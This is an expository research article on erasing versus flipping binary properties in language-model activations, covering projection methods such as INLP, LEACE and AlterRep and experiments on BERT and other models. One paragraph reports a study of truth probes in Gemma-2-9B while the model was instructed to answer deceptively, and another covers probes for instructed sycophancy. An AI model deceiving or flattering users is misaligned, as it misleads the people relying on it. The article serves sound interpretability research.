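# Flipping a binary property in a language model's activations, compared with erasing the concept

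## Binary properties in activations, and what it means to erase or flip one

A language model processes text by turning it into lists of numbers, and researchers can recover many facts about the text from those numbers. Some of these facts have only two possible values, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, whether a statement is true or false, or whether a word is inside a relative clause. Researchers can edit the numbers while the model runs to change one such fact and, ideally, nothing else. Concept erasure removes the fact, so that nobody can tell from the numbers which value the text had. A flip replaces the value with its opposite, so that the model processes the text as if, for example, a singular subject were plural. In their simplest form, the two edits use the same formula with one number changed.

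### Tokens, activations and directions

A sentence that begins "The author" might continue with "is" or "are". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B. Each token becomes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. During these revisions, the vector for one token picks up information from other tokens through attention, the part of the network that connects positions in the text. Attention can therefore carry the grammatical number of "author" to the position where the verb has to go.

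An *activation* is the vector a language model computes for one token at one layer. BERT-base, a Google model from 2018 that fills in hidden words, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, which continues a text from left to right, has 48 layers and activations of 1,600 numbers.

Researchers usually assume that subject number varies along some *direction*, a unit vector in the space of activations, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. This is a weaker assumption than that one of those 768 numbers encodes "plural" and nothing else, which is unlikely. If one direction does not capture the property, researchers use several, and all the combinations of those directions make up a *subspace*. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) used up to eight directions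 out of 768 for subject number in BERT.

One common way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, and its list of weights is a direction. The other common way is to compute the *difference in means*, which requires no training. For example, we run the model on many sentences with singular subjects and many with plural ones, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

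A probe and the difference in means usually give different directions. A probe has to separate the groups, so it tilts away from any direction along which activations of the same group vary a lot, even if the group averages lie far apart there. In the textbook case, the best separating direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ measures the spread within the groups. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous range of directions, from a version of this one to the plain difference in means, for detecting truthfulness and sentiment in three recent models and for changing the models' output. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the directions that changed the output best were closer to the difference in means than those that detected the property best. Their edits added a multiple of the direction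 to the activation, which is neither an erasure nor a reflection, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason to check how the direction used in any edit was found.

### One formula for both edits

Write h for an activation, P for the matrix that projects onto the property's subspace, and c for a neutral point that favours neither value. Both edits then have the form

h′ = h − α P(h − c)

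The term P(h − c) is the part of the activation that carries the property, measured from neutral. With α = 1, the edit subtracts all of it, which is *erasure*. With α = 2, the edit subtracts it twice, leaving the activation as far from neutral as before but on the opposite side. This is a *reflection*, the simplest kind of flip. For a subspace with perpendicular unit directions b₁ to bₖ, P(h − c) is the sum of the terms (bⱼ · (h − c)) bⱼ, so the edit changes only k coordinates. Hao and Linzen use the formula with c = 0 and an adjustable α, and expect a flip whenever α is at least 2. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) write out the cases α = 1 and α = 2 for a single direction and identify the second as a Householder reflection, the mirror image of a vector across a plane.

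The choice of neutral point determines where a flip sends an activation. Suppose that singular subjects average 14 along the number direction and plural subjects average 10. Reflecting around the midpoint, 12, sends 14 to 10, the plural average. Reflecting around zero sends 14 to −14, far from any activation the model produces on its own. Gaintseva and colleagues derive general solutions with an offset that makes the average of the whole dataset the neutral point. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also prefer the average to zero when they overwrite activations because, they argue, zero has no special meaning inside a network.

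An average is neutral only if both values are about equally common. If there are nine singular sentences for every plural one, the overall average is 13.6, and reflecting a typical singular activation around it moves the activation from 14 to 13.2, which is still clearly singular.

Instead of calculating the new coordinate from the old one, an experimenter can also set it to a chosen value:

h′ = h − Ph + Pt

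where t is a target, for instance the average activation for plural subjects. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, do this in GPT-2 and Llama 2. They keep the part of h outside the subspace and insert an inside part from other texts that have the desired value. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, fix only the side. Their method reverses a coordinate if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary between the two values and otherwise leaves its sign alone, so every activation ends up with the value the experimenter picked.

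### A worked example in two dimensions

Guerner and colleagues illustrate erasure with a two-dimensional space in which one axis represents grammatical number and the other the identity of the word. If number is on the first axis, with singular positive, plural negative and c = 0, the number direction is (1, 0). Let the activation for "author" be h = (3, 4), and let plural subjects average −2 on the number axis.

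| Edit | Result | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Erase (α = 1) | (0, 4) | 3 |
| Reflect (α = 2) | (−3, 4) | 6 |
| Set to the plural average | (−2, 4) | 5 |

The second coordinate stays at 4 throughout, so the word is still "author".

A reflection always moves the activation exactly twice as far as an erasure around the same neutral point. A flip may be fine-grained in the sense that it changes the value of one property and leaves the others alone, but the greater distance makes an unnatural activation more likely. Setting the coordinate to the average of the opposite class avoids some of that risk, but it also removes any variation among singular subjects along that axis.

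Reflection also preserves all the information in an activation. Reflecting (−3, 4) again restores (3, 4). A probe that gave the original activation a score of 3 now gives −3, and anyone who knows about the edit can reverse the sign to recover the original score. Gaintseva and colleagues express this through the covariance between activations and labels, which erasure reduces to zero, while a flip reverses its sign and keeps its size. Erasure cannot be undone in this way, because (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both become (0, 4). Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, builds a theory on this shared erased point, which links an activation to its counterfactual partner. Someone who wants to keep gender out of the data that a hiring classifier receives would therefore choose erasure, since a reflection would leave the gender information in place.

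When a property is either present or absent, switching it off means moving its coordinate to where it sits when the property is absent. Erasure moves the coordinate only halfway there, leaving an activation that resembles neither case. Reflection switches the property off in activations that had it, but also adds it to those that didn't. To switch the property off everywhere, the experimenter has to set the coordinate to its "absent" value in every activation.

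All of this assumes that the number axis contains all the information about grammatical number. Guerner and colleagues construct a small counterexample in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Erasing the number axis is the right edit there, but number is still readable afterwards because the word alone determines it. Making number unreadable would require deleting the word as well. A flip has the same problem, since it leaves a plural coordinate next to a word that occurs only in the singular. Methods that compute the best linear erasure in closed form, from averages and covariances, also have this problem.

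### Telling the edits apart by what the model does

The model's output is a better test of an edit than a probe, which can only check whether the edit changed what that probe detects. The output also clearly distinguishes erasure from flipping. Hao and Linzen give BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" in the gap, and count the more probable verb as the answer. An unedited model that conjugates verbs well scores close to 100%. If an edit has erased subject number, the model no longer has the information it needs to choose and should be right about 50% of the time. If the edit has flipped subject number, the model should choose "are" for one author and "is" for several, and accuracy should fall towards 0%.

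An edit that scrambles the activation can also bring accuracy down to 50%, so that figure alone does not show whether the edit cleanly erased the concept or just damaged the activation. The 0% result is much harder to get by accident, because the model must still match the verb to a grammatical number, but to the opposite one nearly every time.

The 50% also depends on a balanced test set, because a model without information about number may default to one verb form rather than guess at random. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that GPT-2 favoured the correct verb by a wider margin after plural subjects than after singular ones, and suggested that plural verbs may be the default. If a model with that default lost all information about number and always answered "are", it would score 100% on plural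 subjects and 0% on singular ones. An experimenter who tested only singular subjects would mistake the erasure for a perfect flip. The forced choice also doesn't measure what else the edit changed, so some researchers score an edit's completeness (how fully it changed the property) separately from its selectivity (how little it changed anything else).

### Activation patching

An experimenter can change a property inside a model without knowing its direction by copying in an activation from another input, which is called *activation patching*. In the recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda give, the experimenter chooses two similar prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. While running the model on the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token with the saved one,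 and measures how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the information that distinguishes the prompts affects the prediction.

The difference between the two inputs determines what a patch tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that track the language of the text, and could leave those that recall the landmark's city unaffected. For a binary property, the natural choice is a pair of inputs that differ only in that property. Finlayson and colleagues change "author" to "authors", keep the rest of the prompt the same, and set individual neurons (single coordinates of the network's internal vectors) to the values they would have had with the other subject.

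Patching can replace the whole activation or only the part in the property's subspace. Suppose "authors" has the activation (−2, 5) in the two-dimensional example, because the two words differ in slightly more than number. A full patch turns (3, 4) into (−2, 5). A patch restricted to the number axis gives (−2, 4), which is the third edit in the table, with its target taken from a real sentence. A reflection estimates that target from geometry, so a patch between paired sentences is a useful standard for judging it.

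### Reading a property and using it

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs with singular subjects, so that subject number could not help with the task. Probes still predicted subject number from the networks' sentence vectors with 76 to 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher (77 to 82%) for networks trained on both singular and plural subjects. Much of the information probably came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with.

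Editing tests can reveal the same gap in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet erasing depth did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Depth may still have mattered, because further edits inside the attention mechanism indicated that the readable directions helped to form that link.

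Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into thousands of features. Removing 16 features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

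An edit meant to erase a property can instead flip it in one direction. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features by setting them to zero changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Apparently zero was not neutral here, and the edit removed evidence for "True" without replacing it.

A successful flip is stronger evidence than a failed one, as Hao and Linzen acknowledge. If a flip reverses the model's answers and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact, that is good evidence that the model uses the property in the place the experimenter edited. If the flip fails, the model may still use the property in a form that the method for finding the subspace missed, or it may have a spare copy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the ones normally responsible, and cite a case in which the backups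 compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

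## Erasing part of speech from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased part of speech from BERT's activations to find out whether the model uses it to predict words. They argued that if it does, predictions should get worse once the activations no longer distinguish nouns from determiners. The numbers are dated, but two later teams repeated the experiment with other erasure methods, so it is a good case for seeing how much the result depends on the method.

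The experiment covered six properties. Two were part of speech, with a coarse set of 12 tags and a fine set of 45. The others included dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role (41 values), and two binary properties: whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one. In the main test, the researchers edited the activations of BERT's last layer, which the model then only has to turn into words. They ran the test with the word to be predicted either visible to BERT or hidden by a mask. Without edits, BERT gets 94% right when the word is visible and 57% when it is masked.

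When the word was visible, erasing the coarse tags lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Any large enough edit does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions, which lowered accuracy only to 89.7%. They concluded that part of speech matters for word prediction. By contrast, erasing phrase starts slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though probes could detect them with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common value.

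Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy most on function words. With the word masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the edited model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The predictions drifted towards content words even though erasure does not specify a target value.

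The same team also erased binary distinctions between one tag and all the rest. Accuracy over all masked words fell by 5.9 points when they erased whether a word was a determiner, and by 1.2 points when they erased whether it was a noun. Random removals lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, so the noun result is barely distinguishable from general damage.

### Removing one probe after another

The erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced mainly to keep attributes such as gender out of word vectors and classifiers. It works as follows:

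1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the probe gives a score of zero. For a binary property and a probe with unit weight vector w, this replaces h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations. If it still beats always guessing the commonest value, project again.

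For a binary property, INLP removes one dimension per round. A probe for 12 tags has 12 weight vectors, and each round removes them all. In the test with visible words, erasing the coarse tags took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from a 768-dimensional space. For dependency labels with the word masked, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the space has. Accuracy was then 4.67% whether the directions came from probes or were random, presumably because no information was left in the activations.

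Even a property as simple as gender or number can remain detectable after the first projection, because the best probe's direction can differ from the difference in means. Suppose that the averages for singular and plural subjects differ by (4, 1), and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The best probe points along (1, 4), since the second coordinate is much less noisy. If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, it classifies about 92% of activations correctly. Projecting out its direction only reduces the distance between the averages from 4.1 to 3.6, and a new probe is still about 83% accurate. A second round would remove the remaining information, but it would also delete the whole activation, which has only two dimensions. Projecting out the difference in means, (4, 1), makes the averages equal in one step and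 keeps the other dimension.

That one-step edit is mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed as a replacement for INLP in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In the gender experiments from *Null It Out*, one mean projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 projections. They also examined a puzzling benefit of INLP, which had raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.37 to 0.49. Mean projection alone did not have this effect, but following it with random projections did. This suggests that INLP's later rounds were doing much the same thing as random deletion, at least by this measure.

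Another way to avoid the repetition is to choose the projection against the best possible probe from the start. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that may delete only k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

The method, R-LACE, trains the probe to predict the labels yₙ from the projected activations, and trains the projection to make the probe fail. Projections are awkward to optimise because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages, namely the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It takes a gradient step for the probe, then one for the matrix, and then moves the matrix back to the nearest matrix in this set.

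A probe on BERT activations for short biographies identified the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. R-LACE reduced this to 52.5% by deleting a single direction, while one round of INLP left it at 99.0%. A hundred rounds of INLP reduced it to 53.2%, but also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. With R-LACE, profession accuracy was still 78.9%. *Null It Out* had concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Given the R-LACE result, that number reflected the INLP procedure more than how BERT represents gender.

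### When one direction is enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when a property has been linearly erased. They say activations *linearly guard* a property if no linear predictor of it can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function (including cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers). This holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property, or equivalently, if every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with every label.

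If all classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor can't do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. Replacing each activation with its class average can't raise the predictor's expected loss, and when those averages are equal, the predictor receives the same input every time and can only make a constant guess.

The averages of k classes differ along at most k − 1 directions, so an erasure has to remove at most that many dimensions. For a binary property, this is one direction, the difference in means. For 18 part-of-speech tags, the maximum is 17.

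The guarantee is about a linear probe's loss, and its accuracy can still be high. Suppose that 90% of singular activations are −1 and the other 10% are +9, while all plural activations are 0. Both groups average 0, so the condition holds, but a cut at −0.5 classifies 95% of activations correctly if the groups are equally large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull the average away from most of the points in this way. Linear guarding also doesn't stop nonlinear probes. After INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender in word vectors from 100% to 49%, a small neural network still achieved 85%.

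Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure) picks the smallest. Let X be the activation, Z the label written as a list of zeros with a one marking the property's value, and AX + b the edited activation. The problem is then to

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0

Since Cov(AX + b, Z) equals A Cov(X, Z), the constraint only says which directions A has to send to zero. It leaves open where everything else ends up, and the least-squares objective decides that. The solution is

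h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − c)

where c is the overall average. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Q projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. This is the erasure formula from before, with α = 1 and W⁺QW in the place of P. The new projection is usually oblique, meaning that it doesn't move activations at right angles to the surface they land on.

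For a binary property, the solution simplifies to

h′ = h − [v · (h − c) / v · Δμ] Δμ, with v = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here v is the textbook probe direction and Δμ is the difference in means. LEACE therefore measures the property along v and moves the activation along Δμ, using both directions where other methods treat them as alternatives. In the two-coordinate example, it moves activations by an average squared distance of 6.4, compared with 8.0 for mean projection.

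### Repeating the BERT experiment

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, using 18 coarse part-of-speech tags and leaving the input words visible. They erased the tag information from one layer at a time, ran the later layers as usual, and measured how well BERT predicted words. LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360. After INLP, a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common tag.

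Erasing part of speech with LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues trust the LEACE result more, because INLP deletes almost half of the activation and so disrupts many things besides part of speech. In the original study, Elazar and colleagues used INLP but subtracted the loss caused by a random removal of the same size, and with visible words they also found the peak at layer 11. Their control apparently corrects for some of INLP's side effects.

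Erasing a property from a layer may have little effect even if the layer contains it, because later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, probably because the visible word itself reveals its tag. When the word was masked, erasing the tags from layer 2 left probes on all later layers at 33 to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Where an edit works best thus depends on whether the model can get the same information elsewhere, which makes it hard to say where BERT "stores" part of speech.

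In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) went back to the last layer and compared three methods on the original tags. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% without any edit.

| Erased property | INLP | Random, as many directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
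| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

In the new run, INLP did less harm than random deletion of the same size for dependency labels and fine tags, so its large effects are not evidence that BERT uses these properties. The original study had reported the reverse for both. For fine tags, random deletion left accuracy at 56% in the original study and 5% in the new run. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how INLP trains its probes, which made it run for more rounds and remove 765 directions instead of 585. Because the result can change with the random seed, it is a poor basis for claims about BERT.

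Mean projection and LEACE removed only as many directions as the property has values, and removing that many random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. Both methods had small effects, but clearly larger than those of removing random directions. For coarse part of speech, accuracy fell by 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, compared with the 32-point loss reported in 2020. With the word masked, accuracy started at 57% and fell by 8 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. BERT does seem to use part of speech in its last layer, though far less than the first experiment suggested. These figures come from a single run, although the researchers say they got similar results whenever they repeated a run.

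The last two columns differ only because mean projection and LEACE leave the activation in different places. When fitted to the same data, both delete the same directions, and a linear probe retrained on either result could recover exactly the same information. But BERT's word-prediction layer isn't retrained, so its accuracy depends on the activation's position as well as on the missing information. Even when linear erasure is perfect, the drop in accuracy partly measures how far the edit has moved activations from those the rest of the model was trained to use.

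Belrose and colleagues erase a concept at every layer with a method they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the second layer, fit again, and so on. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no visible effect. An older method called spectral attribute removal, which deletes the directions that covary with the label but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. In Pythia-12B, even LEACE raised it from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting each token from its frequency alone gives a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information shouldn't do worse than that, so the two edits that did must have disrupted more than part of speech.

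### Deleting what correlates with the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe doesn't isolate the concept. They assume conditions that favour the probe, in which the concept has its own coordinates, separate from those for the model's main task, and the concept coordinates alone are enough to classify every example correctly. They prove that a probe trained to leave the widest possible margin between the two groups will still put weight on the task coordinates if these help to separate the examples closest to the boundary, because using both sets of coordinates widens the margin.

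Projecting out such a slanted direction mixes the two kinds of coordinates. For example, a classifier might predict people's professions without using gender. After one round of INLP aimed at gender, part of the gender coordinate is mixed into the profession coordinate, so the classifier can give two people with the same profession different predictions because of their gender. More rounds eventually delete the profession coordinate as well.

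To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so the classifiers never learned to use it. Erasing the concept should then have made no difference. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data that INLP used, the classifier guessed at random after the erasure. The accuracy of classifiers for two Twitter tasks fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of these classifiers relied on the concept.

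Comparison with random directions does not answer this objection, because random directions are not especially likely to affect correlated features. Elazar and colleagues also ran a stronger check, in which they attached the correct tag to each edited activation and retrained the word-prediction layer. If the edit had destroyed much else, the tag alone should not restore accuracy. With INLP, accuracy recovered to 97% for the coarse tags but reached only 74% for dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got 96% or more for all three properties with mean projection and LEACE. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the check is lenient, since a retrained layer can learn to work around damage.

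LEACE and mean projection don't train a probe, so the objection that the target may survive doesn't apply to them. The objection about correlated features still does. If negated sentence pairs are usually contradictory, their average activation also differs from that of other pairs in the contradiction features, so making the averages equal changes those features. As with "go" and "walk", negation stays readable until the edit also removes the correlated clue. Kumar and colleagues want an edit that removes only what the concept itself causes, while linear guarding requires that no linear probe can read the concept. No edit can do both when the concept is correlated with other features.

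The remedy is to break the correlation in the data used to fit the edit. In the negation experiment, the contradiction classifier did not collapse when the two labels were uncorrelated. For similar reasons, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender probe in *Null It Out* on people from a single profession. Kumar and colleagues recommend using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are feasible for subject number but hardly for part of speech, because changing a noun into a determiner changes nearly everything about the word. BERT's loss of 4 to 8 points therefore comes from removing part of speech together with any linear information correlated with it.

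### Shrinking a coordinate does not erase it

If an edit shrinks the property's coordinate instead of deleting it, a new probe can still recover the property. In the formula h′ = h − αP(h − c), this means choosing α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, a coordinate of 3 becomes 0.3. A probe trained before the edit may well fail, but a new one can compensate by multiplying its weight on that coordinate by ten.

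A conceptor is a matrix C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the covariance matrix of the activations and a sets the strength. Multiplying the activations by I − C shrinks them along the directions in which they vary most, but never to exactly zero. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) point out in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* that this edit is therefore invertible, so for every linear probe on the original activations there is another that gives identical scores on the edited ones.

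The researchers used probes to detect whether a model had been instructed to show a trait or its opposite. They tested three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. The probes' balanced accuracy was 89.3% both on the raw activations and after the soft filter. Deleting one direction with LEACE reduced it to 66.3%, and deleting 20 directions with INLP reduced it to 66.9%, while deleting the same numbers of random directions had almost no effect. LEACE didn't reduce accuracy to chance (50%) because its guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. The researchers fitted it using averages from 120 examples, which are only estimates, and tested it on other examples.

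An edit's effect on readability can also differ from its effect on behaviour. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after the LEACE and INLP edits, so the drop to 66% does not show whether the models would have become any less sycophantic. They did generate text with the soft filter, as part of a larger edit that also doubled each activation's distance from an average. Including the filter made nothing unreadable but changed 285 of 480 responses, though it did not consistently weaken the traits. In BERT, erasing phrase boundaries made that information unreadable but did not worsen word prediction with visible words.

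## Reflecting relative clauses and subject number in BERT

Erasing phrase starts barely affected BERT's word predictions, perhaps because most words are easy to guess without knowing exactly where a phrase begins. But some words depend on these boundaries. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb comes after the relative clause "the officers love" and has to agree with "skater". It would have to agree with "officers" if it were inside the clause. In 2021, Ravfogel and colleagues used sentences like this to test a flip. If an edit makes BERT treat the verb as part of the clause, its prediction should shift from "is" towards "are". In 2023, Hao and Linzen used the same sentences and the same method for finding directions to flip the subject's number instead.

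Both experiments are now old, but they are still useful to compare because the second flip had a far greater effect than the first, even though the experiments share much of their design.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

AlterRep, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, begins like an erasure. INLP, which trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats, runs for eight rounds on words inside and outside relative clauses. This yields eight perpendicular unit directions, w₁ to w₈. Their combinations form the *row space*, named after the matrix whose rows are these directions, and everything perpendicular to them forms the *null space*. An activation is the sum of a part in the null space, n, and a part in the row space:

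h = n + λ₁w₁ + … + λ₈w₈, with λⱼ = wⱼ · h

An erasure would keep n and drop the rest. AlterRep keeps the rest but chooses its signs. If positive coordinates stand for "inside a clause", the two possible edits are

inside: h⁺ = n + α(|λ₁|w₁ + … + |λ₈|w₈)

outside: h⁻ = n − α(|λ₁|w₁ + … + |λ₈|w₈)

The directions are perpendicular, so changing one coordinate leaves the other seven alone, and all eight probes put the edited activation on the chosen side. (The proof assumes that each probe's boundary passes through zero.)

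Suppose a verb outside the clause has the coordinates −2 and 0.5 on two of the directions. A plain reflection gives 2 and −0.5, so the two probes still classify the verb differently. AlterRep's inside edit gives 2 and 0.5 with α = 1, and 8 and 2 with α = 4, the value used in the main experiment. Such conflicts are probably common, because INLP's later probes can use only the weak traces that earlier ones left behind.

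AlterRep defines α differently from the general formula h − αP(h − c). The exact mirror image requires α = 1 in AlterRep but α = 2 in the general formula. When AlterRep reverses a coordinate λ with α = 4, the result is −4λ, which corresponds to α = 5 in the general formula.

The probes learned from artificial sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is in a relative clause only in the first, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word. All verbs were in the past tense, which in English mostly looks the same in the singular and the plural. If the probes' directions also encoded verb number, they could produce agreement errors directly, and those errors wouldn't be evidence about relative clauses.

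### The effect on agreement

The test covered five kinds of relative clause, with 1,750 sentences each. Ravfogel and colleagues hid the main verb, edited the activation at its position in one layer, and let the later layers run as usual. They then recorded the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". The edit should matter only if the clause contains an *attractor*, a noun that differs in number from the subject. Without edits, the wrong verb's share in sentences with an attractor was about 8%.

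The inside edit raised it by up to 14 points, at layer 7. The outside edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped with those of the unedited model. The outside edit had little room for improvement because BERT usually represented the verb as outside the clause already, and the edit mostly pushed that representation further in the same direction.

Among sentences where BERT initially preferred the wrong verb, the outside edit lowered the error by up to 16 points and switched BERT's preference to the right verb in up to 30% of cases. The 30% is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT got none of these sentences right before the edit, so even a random change could only raise the score.

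If the subject and the noun in the clause have the same number, a clean edit should make no difference, since the verb has the same form either way. It should also make no difference in "The officer ___ nice", which has no relative clause. The researchers found no significant change in either case. They also applied the sign rule to ten random eight-dimensional subspaces, but the changes were very small and did not fit the predicted pattern. So the 14 points can't be due merely to pushing an activation hard along eight arbitrary directions.

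The results were similar for a range of strengths and dimensions, but errors also rose in the control sentences with α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, α = 6. The researchers suspect that such large edits produce activations unlike any that BERT normally computes.

Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on the others, though less well. The kinds differ, for example, in whether the clause describes the object of its own verb ("the conspiracy that the employee welcomed") or the subject ("the employee that welcomed the conspiracy"). The partial transfer suggests that BERT's code for relative clauses has a part shared across kinds and a part specific to each, since directions should not transfer at all between separate codes and should work equally well on every kind if there were a single code.

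In BERT-base, probes classified words as inside or outside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the word embeddings, but the edits had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12. In BERT-large, they had that effect in layers 12 to 17 of 24. Smaller versions of BERT were more sensitive to random edits, perhaps because eight directions make up a larger share of their activation dimensions (6% of 128 in BERT-tiny, compared with 1% of 768 in BERT-base). In BERT-tiny, edits along the clause directions did not have the predicted effect in any layer.

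*Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, treats such interventions as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntactic features. "Preliminary" seems right for AlterRep because, although the direction of the change and the controls are convincing, BERT still gave the correct verb about 78% of the combined probability of the correct and incorrect verbs after the most effective edit.

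### Reversing the number of the subject

Hao and Linzen trained INLP on activations at the position of the subject, with equal numbers of singular and plural examples. They repeated this five times, each with a new sample of 4,000 activations. The edit was a reflection around zero, without AlterRep's check on each sign. They tried two, four and eight directions and values of α from 2 to 5, and the effect grew with both the number of directions and α. The main results use eight directions and α = 5, so this edit also turns λ into −4λ.

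The *global* version of the experiment edits the activations of every word in the sentence, while the *local* version edits only the subject's. The global edit also reverses the number of the other nouns, so if it works, BERT should treat "The author that the teachers admire" roughly as "The authors that the teacher admires" and continue with "are".

Before the edit, BERT gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 91.7% of sentences. After a global edit at layer 8, it gave the incorrect verb the higher probability in 84.6%, so the edit reversed BERT's predictions rather than just erasing the distinction. The local edit at the same layer reduced accuracy to 57.5%, but this is an average over two kinds of sentences that responded very differently, so it is misleading as evidence of a slightly incomplete erasure.

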